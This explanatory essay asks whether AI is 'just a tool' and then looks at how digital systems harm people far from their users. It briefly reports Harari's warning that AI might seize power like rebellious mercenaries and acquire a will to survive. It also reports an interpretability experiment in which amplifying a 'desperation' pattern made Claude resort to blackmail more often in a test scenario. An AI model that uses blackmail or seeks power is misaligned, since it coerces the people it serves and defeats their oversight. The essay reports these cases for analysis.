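# Is AI just a tool? Digital systems that act at a distance, and who answers for them

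## What people mean by "just a tool"

People who adopt the tool framing of artificial intelligence describe AI as an instrument that people use, like a hammer, and draw conclusions from that about how risky it is or who is to blame when it does harm. Frank Elavsky (2025), a researcher who studies tool-making, quotes the everyday version he keeps hearing in his blog post *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*: "AI is just a tool - it matters how you use it." A hammer stays where its owner left it, and nobody blames the hammer when the person holding it breaks a window instead of driving a nail. If AI is the same sort of thing, then worries about AI are really about what people do with it.

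Many people who call AI a tool now compare it to a power tool. Doug Hughes, who runs the education-software company Codio, told the trade publication IT Brew (2026) that AI is a power tool with a lot of capability, but still only one item in a full toolbox. *Praise tools!*, a column by Vanamölder and Vanamölder for the Estonian public broadcaster, likens AI to a cordless circular saw and concludes that people should learn to use it skilfully and take responsibility for the results. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, also calls AI agents tools, but he concludes that the developers who instruct them should be liable (The Straits Times, *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*). This disagreement suggests that calling AI a tool does not settle who is responsible for what it does.

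People also say "just a tool" for reasons that have little to do with blame. *It's just a tool* (2026), from the risk newsletter Complex Machinery, uses the phrase to counter sales talk. It argues that generative AI will probably end up as a humble piece of technology, and that the problem is the movement that promised more. Hughes makes a similar point when he adds that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area) is a long way off. Brett Codes (2026), in *AI is not "just a tool"*, considers the phrase an excuse that software developers use to avoid awkward questions about who trained a model, on what data and at what cost.

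### The instrumental view

All of these speakers draw on an older view of technology in general. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger described it in *The Question Concerning Technology*, an essay from the early 1950s, as something everybody already believes. He wrote that people give two answers when asked what technology is, that it is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. The answers belong together because humans set ends and find the means to reach them. Heidegger called this the "instrumental and anthropological definition". On this instrumental view, people decide what they want and use technology to get it, and technology has no aims of its own.

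Heidegger accepted the definition as correct, and granted that it fits a jet aircraft or a power station as well as it fits a weather vane. But he argued that a correct definition can identify something real about a thing and still miss what is most important about it. He thought this one missed how modern technology changes the way the world appears to people. Once engineers dam the Rhine for a hydroelectric plant, for example, people see the river as a supply of water power. A reader who doubts that claim can still accept the more modest point that an accurate label may leave out the fact one needs.

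The picture is much older than Heidegger. Crul (2023), in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, traces it to Aristotle's contrast between natural things and made things. A tree grows by a principle inside it, while a table gets its form and its purpose from a carpenter. Crul's essay also contains about the fullest statement of the tool picture one could ask for. Tools never trick us. They stay exactly where we leave them, and what they do does not change over time. We can discard them or switch them off when we like, and if something goes wrong we have only ourselves to fault. (A note says that a human "co-authored" this paragraph, which suggests that software wrote the rest.)

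Crul thinks that today's AI has little in common with hammers, and that most people would agree if pressed. They still talk as if the two were alike because the comparison is useful. A firm that treats a chatbot as a tool asks what it is for, tries it on a task, and stops using it for that task if it does badly. Those are sensible steps, and someone who thinks of AI as a colleague or an oracle may forget to take them.

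### Four claims in one phrase

Crul's portrait runs together several ideas that the word "just" tends to weld into one. There are four of them:

1. Neutrality: the thing is neither good nor bad in itself, and one can judge only its uses.
2. Control: it does what its user makes it do.
3. Detachment: its user can put it down and walk away unchanged.
4. Responsibility: only people answer for its effects.

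Comparing AI to a hammer is persuasive because all four claims seem roughly true of a hammer, though philosophers argue even about whether a hammer is neutral. A listener who accepts "AI is a tool" because of one claim ends up accepting the other three without examining them.

But the claims are independent. Control can fail while responsibility remains. A landmine may kill someone decades after the war, when the soldier who laid it no longer has any control over it, yet nobody blames the mine. A cigarette does what the smoker makes it do, but it fails the test of detachment because the smoker cannot easily put it down. Few people would call a thumbscrew neutral, even though its user fully controls it.

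The responsibility claim has two parts. The first is that no artefact can answer for anything, and the second is that some person can. Suppose a sleepwalker picks up a hammer and breaks a window. The hammer went where his hand sent it, and he is no different the next morning, but it would be hard to blame him or anyone else, and silly to blame the hammer. Philosophers who write about machines call this kind of case a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems that no person can fairly be held responsible because nobody controlled it or could foresee it. People who say "only people answer for what AI does" usually mean both parts, but an argument for the first does not establish the second.

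Some of the claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence. Neutrality is a matter for philosophical argument. Researchers can test control by watching what systems do after a user gives an instruction, and detachment by studying the users. Responsibility is a question for ethics and law, and it includes the question of which people are responsible, on which the Vanamölders and Ferguson disagree.

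Calling something a tool settles little, as a dispute between two programmers in October 2026 shows. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, argued that large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) are automation and not tools, because nobody can wield them. Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, replied that automation can be a feature of a tool. A compiler translates a whole program without a person steering each operation, and a spreadsheet recalculates by itself. On this view, people rate tools by qualities such as predictability, but something that is hard to control can still be a tool.

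Huahai seems to have the stronger argument about what the word "tool" means in English, and this broad definition makes "AI is a tool" easy to defend. But it also makes the claim much less reassuring. If a tool can be unpredictable and hard to control, knowing that AI is a tool doesn't tell us whether it will do what its user wants.

### A description and a recommendation

Some people who talk about AI as a tool are proposing that engineers build only tools. They do not claim that every AI system is a tool.

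The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Aguirre (2023) argued that humanity should close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. Keep the Future Human, the website of his essay, calls what would remain "Tool AI", meaning systems that people can keep under control and put to use, and that don't compete with them or take their place. He has since set out some of the conditions, which the show notes to a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements*, list as purpose-built systems under meaningful human control, legal liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the system and international cooperation.

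This prescriptive use (AI should be built and kept as a tool) has a different logic from the descriptive one (AI is a tool). The campaign for Tool AI makes sense only if some AI systems are not tools in Aguirre's sense, or soon will not be, so anyone who finds the recommendation urgent has already stopped treating the description as generally true. Someone who believes that AI simply is a controllable tool may see little reason to add controls, whereas Aguirre wants them because he thinks the systems will not be tools without them. The two uses share a vocabulary, and writers switch between them without noticing.

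### Harari and Margaryan

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the best-known opponent of this description, says that AI is an agent and not a tool. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview with Antonio Jiménez Barca (2026) for the newspaper El País, he defines a tool as something under your full control. A tool can be extremely dangerous, but nuclear energy, for example, does not decide whether to destroy a city or light one. An agent makes decisions. His example is a drone with AI aboard, which could decide which building to fly into. In a talk at Davos, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he described AI as a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

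The rhetoric contains a good argument. Someone who knows what a person holding an ordinary knife wants can predict most of what will happen next. Predicting what the drone will do requires knowing both what its operator wants and how the system selects among the options it encounters. This directly challenges the claim that the operator controls the drone, without relying on any theory of machine minds.

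Harari's case gets weaker as he takes it further. At Davos he told the story of a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it. Harari said leaders understand that mercenaries may rebel but fail to see that AI might take power from them in the same way. The comparison depends on the mercenaries wanting the land, though, and a system can choose its own route to a goal without wanting anything. Harari did say in the same talk that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, but he gave no example of one that had.

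In *AI is not an agent*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute in August 2025, Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, answers him directly. She sorts current talk about AI into three framings. People who see AI as a competitor, among whom she includes Harari, expect it to displace human workers, creativity and eventually control. People who see it as a collaborator speak of partnership and "hybrid intelligence", and credit both human and machine with agency. She also rejects this framing, arguing that collaborators must be of similar status, each capable of intentional action and moral responsibility. The third framing, which she accepts, is that AI is a tool that a person uses for a purpose the person has set.

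Her argument depends on defining an agent as something that acts with forethought, intentionality, "self-reactiveness" (roughly, regulating its own conduct) and "self-reflexivity" (roughly, being able to examine its own thinking). She writes that machines currently lack these capacities.

Margaryan's best reason for not calling the machine an agent is that doing so affects how we see people. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she argues that framing AI as a competitor takes agency from individuals and gives it to machines, or more accurately to those who design and control the machines. Electe's company newsletter *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* makes the point more bluntly. When a platform feeds its users outrage because outrage brings in revenue, people at the company chose that goal, and talk of an alien intelligence excuses them. Such talk also leads people to think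 about containing the machine instead of changing the incentives.

Margaryan's title states as fact that AI is a tool, but her text describes the tool framing as the view that AI "should remain" under human control. That is a recommendation, and an odd one if AI could not escape that control. She also warns that people may grow dependent on AI tools and the logic built into them, and lose some of their autonomy. So while she insists that AI is a tool, she in effect rejects one of the four claims, that users can put these tools down unchanged.

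Much of the disagreement comes from the word "agent", which people use in two senses. In computing, an AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal and chooses and carries out a series of steps towards it. A coding agent told to repair a program may read the files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try a different line, without the user specifying any of these steps. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* credits such systems with "a kind of agency", because they can control computers and make "tool calls", which are requests to other programs that the AI uses as tools. A moral agent is a being that others can properly hold responsible for what it does. A sheepdog chooses its own path around the flock but is not a moral agent, so if it mauls a lamb, the farmer is held responsible.

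On these definitions, Harari's claim that some AI systems are agents, which concerns control, is compatible with Margaryan's claim that none of them is a moral agent, which concerns responsibility. But Margaryan cannot infer that a system is under control from its lack of moral agency, since the sheepdog has no capacity for guilt and can still run off. Even if the terms were clarified, one disagreement would remain, over what counts as forethought. A coding agent that writes out a plan, checks the result and revises the plan does something that at least resembles forethought. Whether it counts depends on whether forethought is a function that a system performs or a state of mind behind that function. Margaryan does not argue that question, and by writing "currently" she allows that the answer could change.

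Others decline to choose between "tool" and "agent". Creative Differences' *AI is not just a tool*, which also responds to Harari, describes AI as an extension of its user. It uses Heidegger's example of a carpenter who, while hammering, attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer, which becomes something like part of the arm until it breaks. The writer L. M. Sacasas prefers to call AI an environment. Both descriptions cast doubt on the idea that AI is detached from its users, an idea that neither "tool" nor "agent" draws attention to.

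### When the framing hides a risk

Every metaphor hides something, but we can use a stricter standard. The tool framing hides a risk if accepting it leads someone to expect less harm than the facts warrant, look for the cause in the wrong place, or omit a safeguard they would otherwise have used. If a careless firm skips safety tests to save money and only afterwards calls its system a tool, the framing did not cause the omission. Applying this test also requires facts about the system, because nobody can tell from the phrase alone where the cause of a harm lies.

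*The dangers of AI*, an opinion piece from JNS, argues that AI is a tool and cannot "plot" to kill anyone, so the main target of a safety programme should not be AI itself. It says the main challenge is to secure the internet, which intruders could exploit long before language models existed. The piece does not expect less harm, and says outright that harmful code might spread like an escaped virus with no plan behind it. But its own example shows that a thing's lack of intentions doesn't settle whether safety work should start with that thing. A virus doesn't plot either, yet a laboratory's safety programme focuses on the virus, including how staff store it, who handles it and what happens if it gets out.

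Elavsky uses the car as an example of an omitted safeguard. Seatbelts save lives whether or not the driver is any good. A carmaker who sincerely believed that only the driving mattered would spend money on driving lessons and leave out the seatbelts. Even if the lessons worked, people would still die in crashes they would have survived with a seatbelt.

Using the phrase to deflate hype carries a similar but smaller danger. Someone persuaded by Complex Machinery that generative AI will not earn what its sellers promise may come to expect less of it in every respect, including harm. The newsletter does not draw that inference, which would be a poor one because a system can lose money for its owner and still harm a stranger.

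The test also works on the opposite claim, that AI systems act beyond human control. The Straits Times reported Ferguson's complaint that AI companies had sometimes described their systems this way, when audit trails later showed the systems carrying out instructions they had been given. If he is right about those cases, talk of runaway agents drew attention away from whoever gave the instructions, and comparing the systems to hammers would have drawn attention to them.

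## Whether hand tools are neutral

Critics of the tool framing often begin by saying that no technology is neutral. If that is true, hammers are not neutral either, so neutrality cannot be what separates a hammer from a chatbot. Testing the claim on hand tools before software can show which objections apply to any artefact.

The neutrality thesis is the claim that we can judge only an artefact's uses. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, gives the usual example of a knife, which one person uses to murder an innocent man and another to peel an orange for someone who is starving. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, although Miller thinks the public and technology developers still largely take it for granted. Heyndels, writing in 2023, found explicit defences hard to find and named the philosopher Joseph Pitt as a clear exception.

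### Pitt's challenge

In *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, Pitt (2014) defines a value as a person's or a group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves them to act. Hammers do not endorse anything. Anyone who still says that an artefact contains a value should be able to find it there, and Pitt thinks nobody can.

Pitt imagines looking at the blueprint of a road bridge and says, "Please point to the place where we see the value." Someone could point to the number for the clearance under the bridge, but the blueprint has many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to pick out one of them as somebody's moral outlook. He doesn't find values in the finished bridge either. He sees bricks, stones and pavement, and wonders what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

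Even if an object contained values, it would be hard to say whose they were. Pitt gives the example of the football stadium at Virginia Tech. The university's president may see prestige in it, the players a step towards a professional career, and the students everything good about the place.

Pitt accepts one sense in which technology carries values, but he considers it trivial. Suppose engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or by a much cheaper new one. How sure they need to be that the new method is safe depends on how they weigh safety against money, so the ceiling reflects their priorities. But every human decision reflects somebody's priorities, so on Pitt's view ceilings are not special in this respect.

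He also worries that people will use machines as an excuse for their own acts. "You choose to use this machine to commit that act," he writes, so you cannot blame the machine. Miller replies that arms companies and dealers also make excuses when they say they merely provide neutral tools.

### Winner's bridges

The best-known reply to the neutrality thesis is a 1980 essay, older than Pitt's paper, in which the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people can settle a political question through the design of a physical thing. His main example was the unusually low overpasses above the parkways of Long Island. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low so that buses could not pass underneath, which kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport away from the beaches. Moses needed no segregation law to do this, and there was no vote to contest.

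Historians and sociologists have disputed the story. Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that Moses didn't need low bridges to keep buses and lorries off the parkways, because the law already barred them, and that other roads led to the beaches. The same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper called the story one of their field's "urban legends" and cited timetables for buses that ran to Jones Beach. Miller takes no side and treats Winner's account as true for the sake of argument.

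The doubts about Moses's motive are serious if the claim is that the bridges embody racism, because that claim depends on what he intended. But Winner's more general point was that a design can determine who gets to go where, and there are undisputed cases of that. Miller mentions the New York subway, with its many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. The builders' choices still limit where a passenger in a wheelchair can go, and reversing them would mean digging up much of the network and moving water mains and power lines. Pitt could answer that this is a bad consequence and not a value, since the builders may never have thought about wheelchairs. That seems right as far as it goes, but the design restricts the passenger whatever the builders intended.

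Winner's second kind of case is a technology that requires a certain form of authority. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, whatever the politics of the country that owns it. Engineers could rebuild the Long Island bridges a metre higher and they would still work as bridges, but it is hard to imagine a country safely controlling an atomic bomb by vote. A hammer requires no particular form of authority, so a monastery, an army and a commune can all use the same one.

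### Looking for the value

Miller first responds to Pitt by arguing that a value can be present in an object without being visible there. A blind woman may admire excellence in archery and collect memorabilia of great archers, yet be unable to recognise that excellence in an archer in front of her. Some designs even work better because people overlook them. City councils that want to stop homeless people from sleeping on benches can put bars between the seats, and most passers-by will see only a bench.

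Miller also objects to Pitt's definition of a value because it almost settles in advance that objects can't have values. He prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, in terms of what people care about or how things ought to be. This definition leaves open whether a material object could have a value.

In the second part, Miller argues that people can find values in artefacts by asking what the parts are for. Winner, for example, began by wondering why the bridges were so low. Miller turns this approach into a test. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. His gravest example, from the philosopher Eric Katz, is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had more chambers than ordinary crematorium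 furnaces, so that they could burn bodies faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart. The needs of an ordinary funeral could not justify this combination.

The third condition is hard to meet, and I would expect Miller's own examples to have trouble with it.

A bar in the middle of a bench also helps an older person stand up. Low bridges cost less than high ones, and if the law kept buses off the parkways anyway, the engineers had an ordinary reason to build the bridges low.

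A claw hammer does not meet the conditions either. Its weight, long handle and flat steel face all serve to drive nails, and whether driving nails is good or bad depends only on what someone is building. Miller offers his test as a sufficient condition for not being neutral, so failing it doesn't prove that the hammer is neutral, but his argument gives no reason to think it isn't. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two other critics of the neutrality thesis, make a similar distinction. They say that a sea dike embodies safety because protecting people from floods can hardly be separated from keeping them safe, while the function of a knife is clearly separate from the ends it serves. A thumbscrew is like the dike in that its function can hardly be separated from a value, though in this case a vile one.

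Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that objects last. The people who made a decision can die, change their minds or lose an election, but what they built remains. This is a good answer to Pitt for bridges and subways, but it has less force for a hammer, which its owner can replace in an afternoon.

### The gun and the person holding it

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that a person and a gun both change when the person picks up the gun, and that the two then act as a pair. An angry man who set out only to hurt someone may find himself wanting to kill once he has a gun in his hand, and the gun is no longer what it was when it lay in a drawer. Latour thought that people who say "guns kill people" and people who say "people kill people" make the same mistake, because both assume that the person and the gun stay as they were.

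The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek makes the related claim that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman and the other person into a potential victim, so neither the gun nor the shooter alone accounts for the shooting. He adds that he is not denying human responsibility.

Miller, who sympathises with Verbeek, points out that people experience carrying a gun differently. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, remembered that carrying a gun as a teenager was intoxicating, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. A commentary from Santa Clara University argues that a gun doesn't force anyone to kill but can gradually make its owner more inclined to, which fits both men's experiences.

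Latour's claim can be read in two ways. One is that an armed man can do things he could not do unarmed. This is true, but it is equally true of a man with a hammer, and Pitt has no reason to deny it. The other, more interesting reading is that holding an object changes what a person wants. Whether it does depends on the object and the person, and two men's memories are not enough to settle the question. If a gun did change its owner in this way, he could not count on still wanting what he wanted when he decided to buy it. That would be a problem for the claim of detachment, but it would not show that the gun itself contains a value.

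### Devices that shape what people notice

Verbeek built on the work of the American philosopher Don Ihde, who studied how instruments come between people and the world. The Frailest Thing's *The Ethics of Technological Mediation* explains two of the relations Ihde distinguished. In an embodiment relation, people perceive through the device, as a blind man feels the kerb through his stick. In a hermeneutic relation, the device gives them a representation they have to interpret.

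Ihde held that instruments always amplify some aspects of the world and reduce others. Verbeek's example is a tree seen through an infrared camera. Most of what the naked eye would see disappears, but the tree's heat becomes visible, which may help a forester judge its health. Ihde called this directing of attention "technological intentionality". The term is unfortunate because it suggests that the camera has intentions. The argument depends only on the fact that a forester with the camera will notice different things, and may make different decisions, even if her aims are the same.

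However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that technologies shape what people do without determining it, and that people often use them in ways the designers never foresaw. Ihde called this multistability. A hammer can hold down a pile of papers or prop open a door, and it would be difficult to design one that prevented both uses.

### What Heidegger's hammer shows

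In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger described a carpenter who attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer. He called the hammer in use "ready-to-hand". If the head comes loose, or the hammer is too heavy for the job, the carpenter stops and looks at it. The hammer then becomes an object with properties such as weight and length, which Heidegger called "present-at-hand". He thought philosophers had mistakenly treated this detached inspection as the basic way people deal with things. He also observed that a hammer makes sense only together with nails, boards, a workshop and somebody who needs a roof.

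The example counts against the idea that a person first examines a neutral object and then decides what to do with it, since skilled use mostly doesn't work that way. It also gives a reason to distrust users' reports about their tools. A carpenter who is not attending to the hammer is unlikely to notice how it affects his attention, just as people who wear glasses every day soon forget the frames.

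But the example doesn't show that the hammer has a value, or that it changes what the carpenter wants to build. A person can stop noticing a tool because it adds nothing of its own. The carpenter also stops noticing the hammer because he is skilled and it behaves the same way at every stroke. If the head flew off now and then, he would watch it closely. But people can also get used to an unreliable instrument, so when someone stops noticing a piece of software, that is no evidence that it deserves their trust.

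### Weak and strong non-neutrality

These arguments support two different conclusions. Weak non-neutrality is the view that an artefact's design makes some uses easier or more likely than others. Strong non-neutrality is the view that the artefact itself has a value, so we can judge it morally apart from any particular use. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* defends the strong view.

A simple comparison is enough to support the weak view. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* observes that guns are much more biased towards killing people than pillows are, even though people have smothered relatives with pillows. The philosopher David Morrow makes a more careful argument, which John Danaher discusses in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Morrow argues that technologies change how much money or effort people's options take. When something becomes inexpensive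 and easy, more people will do it, including when each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, cited on a page from Aberystwyth University, went as far as to say there are no general-purpose tools.

A hammer is non-neutral in the weak sense because it makes driving nails and breaking windows easy but is no use for tightening a screw. Latour, Verbeek and Ihde add that an artefact may also affect what its user notices or wants, but this is still a claim about effects. Winner's bridges would support the strong view if Moses had the motive Winner attributed to him. Katz's furnaces and the sea dike support it more securely. None of these arguments shows that a hammer is non-neutral in the strong sense.

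Pitt can accept all of weak non-neutrality. He argues that artefacts do not contain values, which leaves open how likely a given design is to lead to someone's death. A legislator could agree with his whole paper and still vote to ban assault rifles. People who say "it's just a tool" tend to move from "there is no value in the object" to "so we need only look at the user". That doesn't follow even for a kitchen knife, which a manufacturer can make with or without a guard that stops the hand from slipping onto the blade.

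Miller thinks the strong view has practical consequences. If a gas chamber were neutral, engineers would have to weigh its possible good uses against the bad ones. If it is evil in itself, they should not build it, whatever the emergency. He also quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their tasks and that they had no scruples because technology seemed morally neutral. Speer's admission is evidence that belief in neutrality can be dangerous, but not that the belief is false. Even an engineer who held it could refuse such work because of what the client plainly intends.

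### Magnifica humanitas

In *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI, Pope Leo XIV writes that technology "is never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design it, pay for it, regulate it and use it. Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), and the Vatican released it ten days later.

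The philosopher Antón Barba-Kay, quoted in L. M. Sacasas's *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, objects that this is exactly what people mean when they call technology neutral: it can serve good or ill, and we have to choose well. He compares the encyclical's description of AI as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" to recommending cocaine as a valuable drug that one should snort with a pinch of salt. He argues that calling AI a tool suggests limited and targeted uses, while AI has as many uses as language and, like a drug, alters the conditions under which people choose and think.

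Vincent Miller, a theologian at the University of Dayton, reads the encyclical differently in the Catholic magazine Commonweal. He counts five places where Leo repeats the point about neutrality, and notes that Leo asks about more than how people use the systems. Leo also asks who designs them, who pays for them and who has a say. In paragraph 117, he treats the vision behind a technology as more important than how people use it.

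Vincent Miller has the stronger argument about neutrality in this exchange. Someone who thinks we can judge only the uses of a technology has no reason to mention the people who finance it, and Leo mentions them before the users. Although the values in Leo's sentence come from people, they do in Winner's account too. But Barba-Kay is right that readers can finish the encyclical still holding the familiar view. An admiring commentary from Harvard Divinity School (2026) concludes that we should let AI be what it really is, "another tool to be employed for the good of all".

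Barba-Kay's cocaine comparison raises a separate objection to the claim of detachment. A drug can change its user even if its makers were honest and the user means well, so better designers and wiser financing might not be enough. This objection needs evidence about what AI does to its users. He also makes the comparison sound more absolute than it is. Surgeons use cocaine as a local anaesthetic in nose operations, where the surgeon, rather than the patient, controls the dose.

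### Whether neural networks are a break

The objections so far apply to artefacts in general, but Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, argues that some AI differs in kind from earlier instruments. Drawing on Ihde, Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he sorts the history of technology into five stages by how devices mediate between people and the world. The stages run from simple passive extensions of the body to artificial neural networks, the type of program behind today's chatbots. He sees a significant break between these networks and simpler AI because the networks are partly autonomous, people cannot see how they reach their results, and their outputs are unpredictable.

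Each of these features has precedents. A horse can refuse a fence, and riders have used horses as instruments for thousands of years. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Casinos use roulette wheels because nobody can predict them. Vacura's case therefore must rest on the combination of these features and on how much people rely on it. A roulette wheel also has only 37 or 38 possible outcomes, while a chatbot can produce almost any text.

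He also seems to draw his dividing line in the wrong place. A network that reads handwritten postcodes is as opaque as many larger ones, but it can only output digits, and a sorting office can measure how often it gets them wrong. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, was not a neural network and worked mainly by searching through possible moves, yet its builders could not foresee what it would play. People's control over a system depends at least as much on what it can do and who checks its results as on the type of program it runs.

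Vacura's argument about opacity is stronger. Engineers build a neural network by running a training procedure that adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs are close to what they want. They do not write the rules the network follows. Pitt could at least find the bridge's clearance on the blueprint, and an engineer who wanted a higher bridge would know which figure to change. A neural network usually has no single figure that an engineer could change to alter a particular behavior.

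Researchers have begun to find partial substitutes. Vincent Miller describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, isolated a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude brought up the bridge in reply to any question. They later isolated 171 patterns that correspond to emotions, and when they amplified the one for desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test scenario. Researchers can now point to such patterns when Pitt asks where in the object the value is supposed to be. He could reply that a pattern of numbers doesn't endorse anything, and he would be right on his definition of a value, but a company deciding whether to give such a system access to its email would still want to know about the pattern.

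## How digital systems affect people far from the user

When a carpenter hammers a nail, the same person acts, notices the result and corrects it. She sees, hears and feels whether the nail has gone in straight before she lifts her arm again. If it has bent, she pulls it out and changes her grip.

A carpenter doesn't see all the effects of her work. If she picks nails that are too short, the roof may lift in a storm fifteen years later, when she has retired and nobody thinks to tell her. But she sees the result of most hammer blows within a second, which is a large part of how carpenters become good at the job.

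Compare an engineer at a job-search website, in an invented but ordinary case. The site is a hosted system, which means that it runs on the company's own computers and recruiters reach it through a browser. The engineer wants to stop recruiters wasting time on people who have already found work, so she changes the ranking rule. Candidates who have logged in during the past month now move up the list. Then several things happen:

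1. The company's servers apply the new rule to every search.
2. A recruiter in another city searches for a night nurse, and the site shows him the first 20 of 300 candidates.
3. He phones eight of them and passes three names to a hospital.
4. The ward manager interviews all three and hires one.
5. A nurse who spent six weeks looking after her father, and never logged in, has dropped from 12th place to 90th. Nobody phones her.

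The engineer sees only the first effect of her action, on a chart showing that recruiters now contact someone sooner. The recruiter has a good list and cannot tell who is missing from it. The manager has met three capable nurses. The nurse has an empty inbox, as she would if no hospital were hiring. Nobody in this chain lied or was obviously careless. But the engineer doesn't know about the nurse, who doesn't know about the rule, and nobody has a reason to connect the rule to the empty inbox.

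If a neural network ranked the candidates, the engineer might not even know that retraining it had made it favour those who had logged in recently.

### Kinds of distance

Digital systems act at a distance through ordinary steps, which in the nurse's case are electricity, software and human decisions. "Distance" here covers at least five things: space, time, the number of steps, the number of people, and knowledge, meaning how much the person who acts can find out about the result.

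Physical distance is the most obvious kind of distance and probably the least important. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg by controlling a robot over a fibre-optic link. They watched every cut on a screen and had nearly as much feedback as a carpenter has when cutting wood. A man who fits a faulty boiler in the flat below his own knows much less about what he is doing to the people he endangers, although he lives just above them.

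In 2009 the Dutch philosopher Katinka Waelbers introduced the term "dissociated technological delegation" for entrusting a task to an artefact in order to affect other people over a greater distance and a longer period. A speed bump, which she takes from Latour, is a very simple example. A council that wants drivers to slow down can build one instead of posting a police officer on the street. The bump works all night with nobody there, but it cannot wave an ambulance through or report that drivers have started to use the next street, as an officer could.

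Waelbers's main case is about traffic diverted from one neighbourhood to another. A committee in a wealthy neighbourhood complained about traffic, and the city council asked a civil servant to deal with it. He had barriers built throughout the area and promised to assess the results in a year. When he did, he found that many drivers had avoided the jammed main road by cutting through a poorer district full of young families. Accidents there had increased, and children playing in the street had died.

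Waelbers says that nobody foresaw this or could have. It is believable that nobody did, but doubtful that nobody could have, since drivers who can't use one street will use another, and anyone with a map could have asked which. The promise to check after a year may have mattered more than the lack of foresight. With a count of cars and accidents after a month, the civil servant could have moved the barriers eleven months sooner.

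Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, had described the general problem thirty years earlier in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He thought earlier moral thinkers could assume that actions had their effects nearby and soon, so ordinary good sense was enough to predict them. Modern technology gave people the power to change far more than they could predict. It also combined the actions of many people who never met, which could produce results none of them intended.

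Jonas concluded that finding out what an action will do becomes a duty in its own right. He also thought that when forecasts disagree about a grave danger, people should give more weight to the worse one. He meant the second rule for threats to the future of humanity, and it would work poorly for a job-search site. An engineer who dropped every change that someone predicted would do harm would also keep all the site's existing faults. The duty to find out applies at any scale, though, and the engineer in the example neglected it without noticing, because she had already concluded from her chart that the change was a success.

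Jonas's account fits best when nobody could have known what would happen. In other cases someone does know, but can't act on the knowledge or doesn't share it. The nurse can't tell the two kinds of case apart, but they call for different remedies, because more research helps only with the first.

### What a rare fault adds up to

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Suppose a change to a system of that size harms one person a week for every 100,000 users, an assumed rate chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It would harm 12,000 people in a week, or 24,000 if the fault went unnoticed for two weeks and affected different people each week.

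The answer depends entirely on the assumed rate. At one harm for every 10 million users, it would be 120 people a week.

A single user would learn almost nothing about such a fault from experience. At one in 100,000 a week, he would have to use the system for about 1,900 years, on average, before he met the fault once, so he can truthfully say that it has always worked for him. A small trial would not help much either. If the company tried the change on 10,000 people for a week, there would be less than a 10% chance of even one harm occurring. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, it would need about 300,000 people, and somebody would still have to recognise the harm.

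Ordinary tools can also cause large numbers of injuries. If a billion people used hammers every week, we would expect more than 12,000 crushed thumbs. But the injured people would know what had hurt them, and each injury would come from a different person's hammer blow, whereas the 12,000 harms in the example all come from one change.

Benefits multiply in the same way. A correction that protects one user in 100,000 from harm would protect 12,000 people a week, and the company could deliver it to all users at once.

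### Separate errors and shared ones

An average doesn't show whether errors happen one at a time or all together. If 1,000 people each do one calculation a day with a 1% chance of error, and their errors are independent, the average is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 errors a day. The standard deviation, which measures how far the daily number typically strays from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most days would have between 7 and 13 errors, and a day with 30 or more would occur less than once in a million days.

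Suppose instead that all 1,000 people use the same software, which on any day has a 1% chance of getting the calculation wrong for everyone and otherwise gets it right for everyone. The average is still 10 errors a day, but about 99 days out of 100 have none and the remaining day has 1,000. The standard deviation is now 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.

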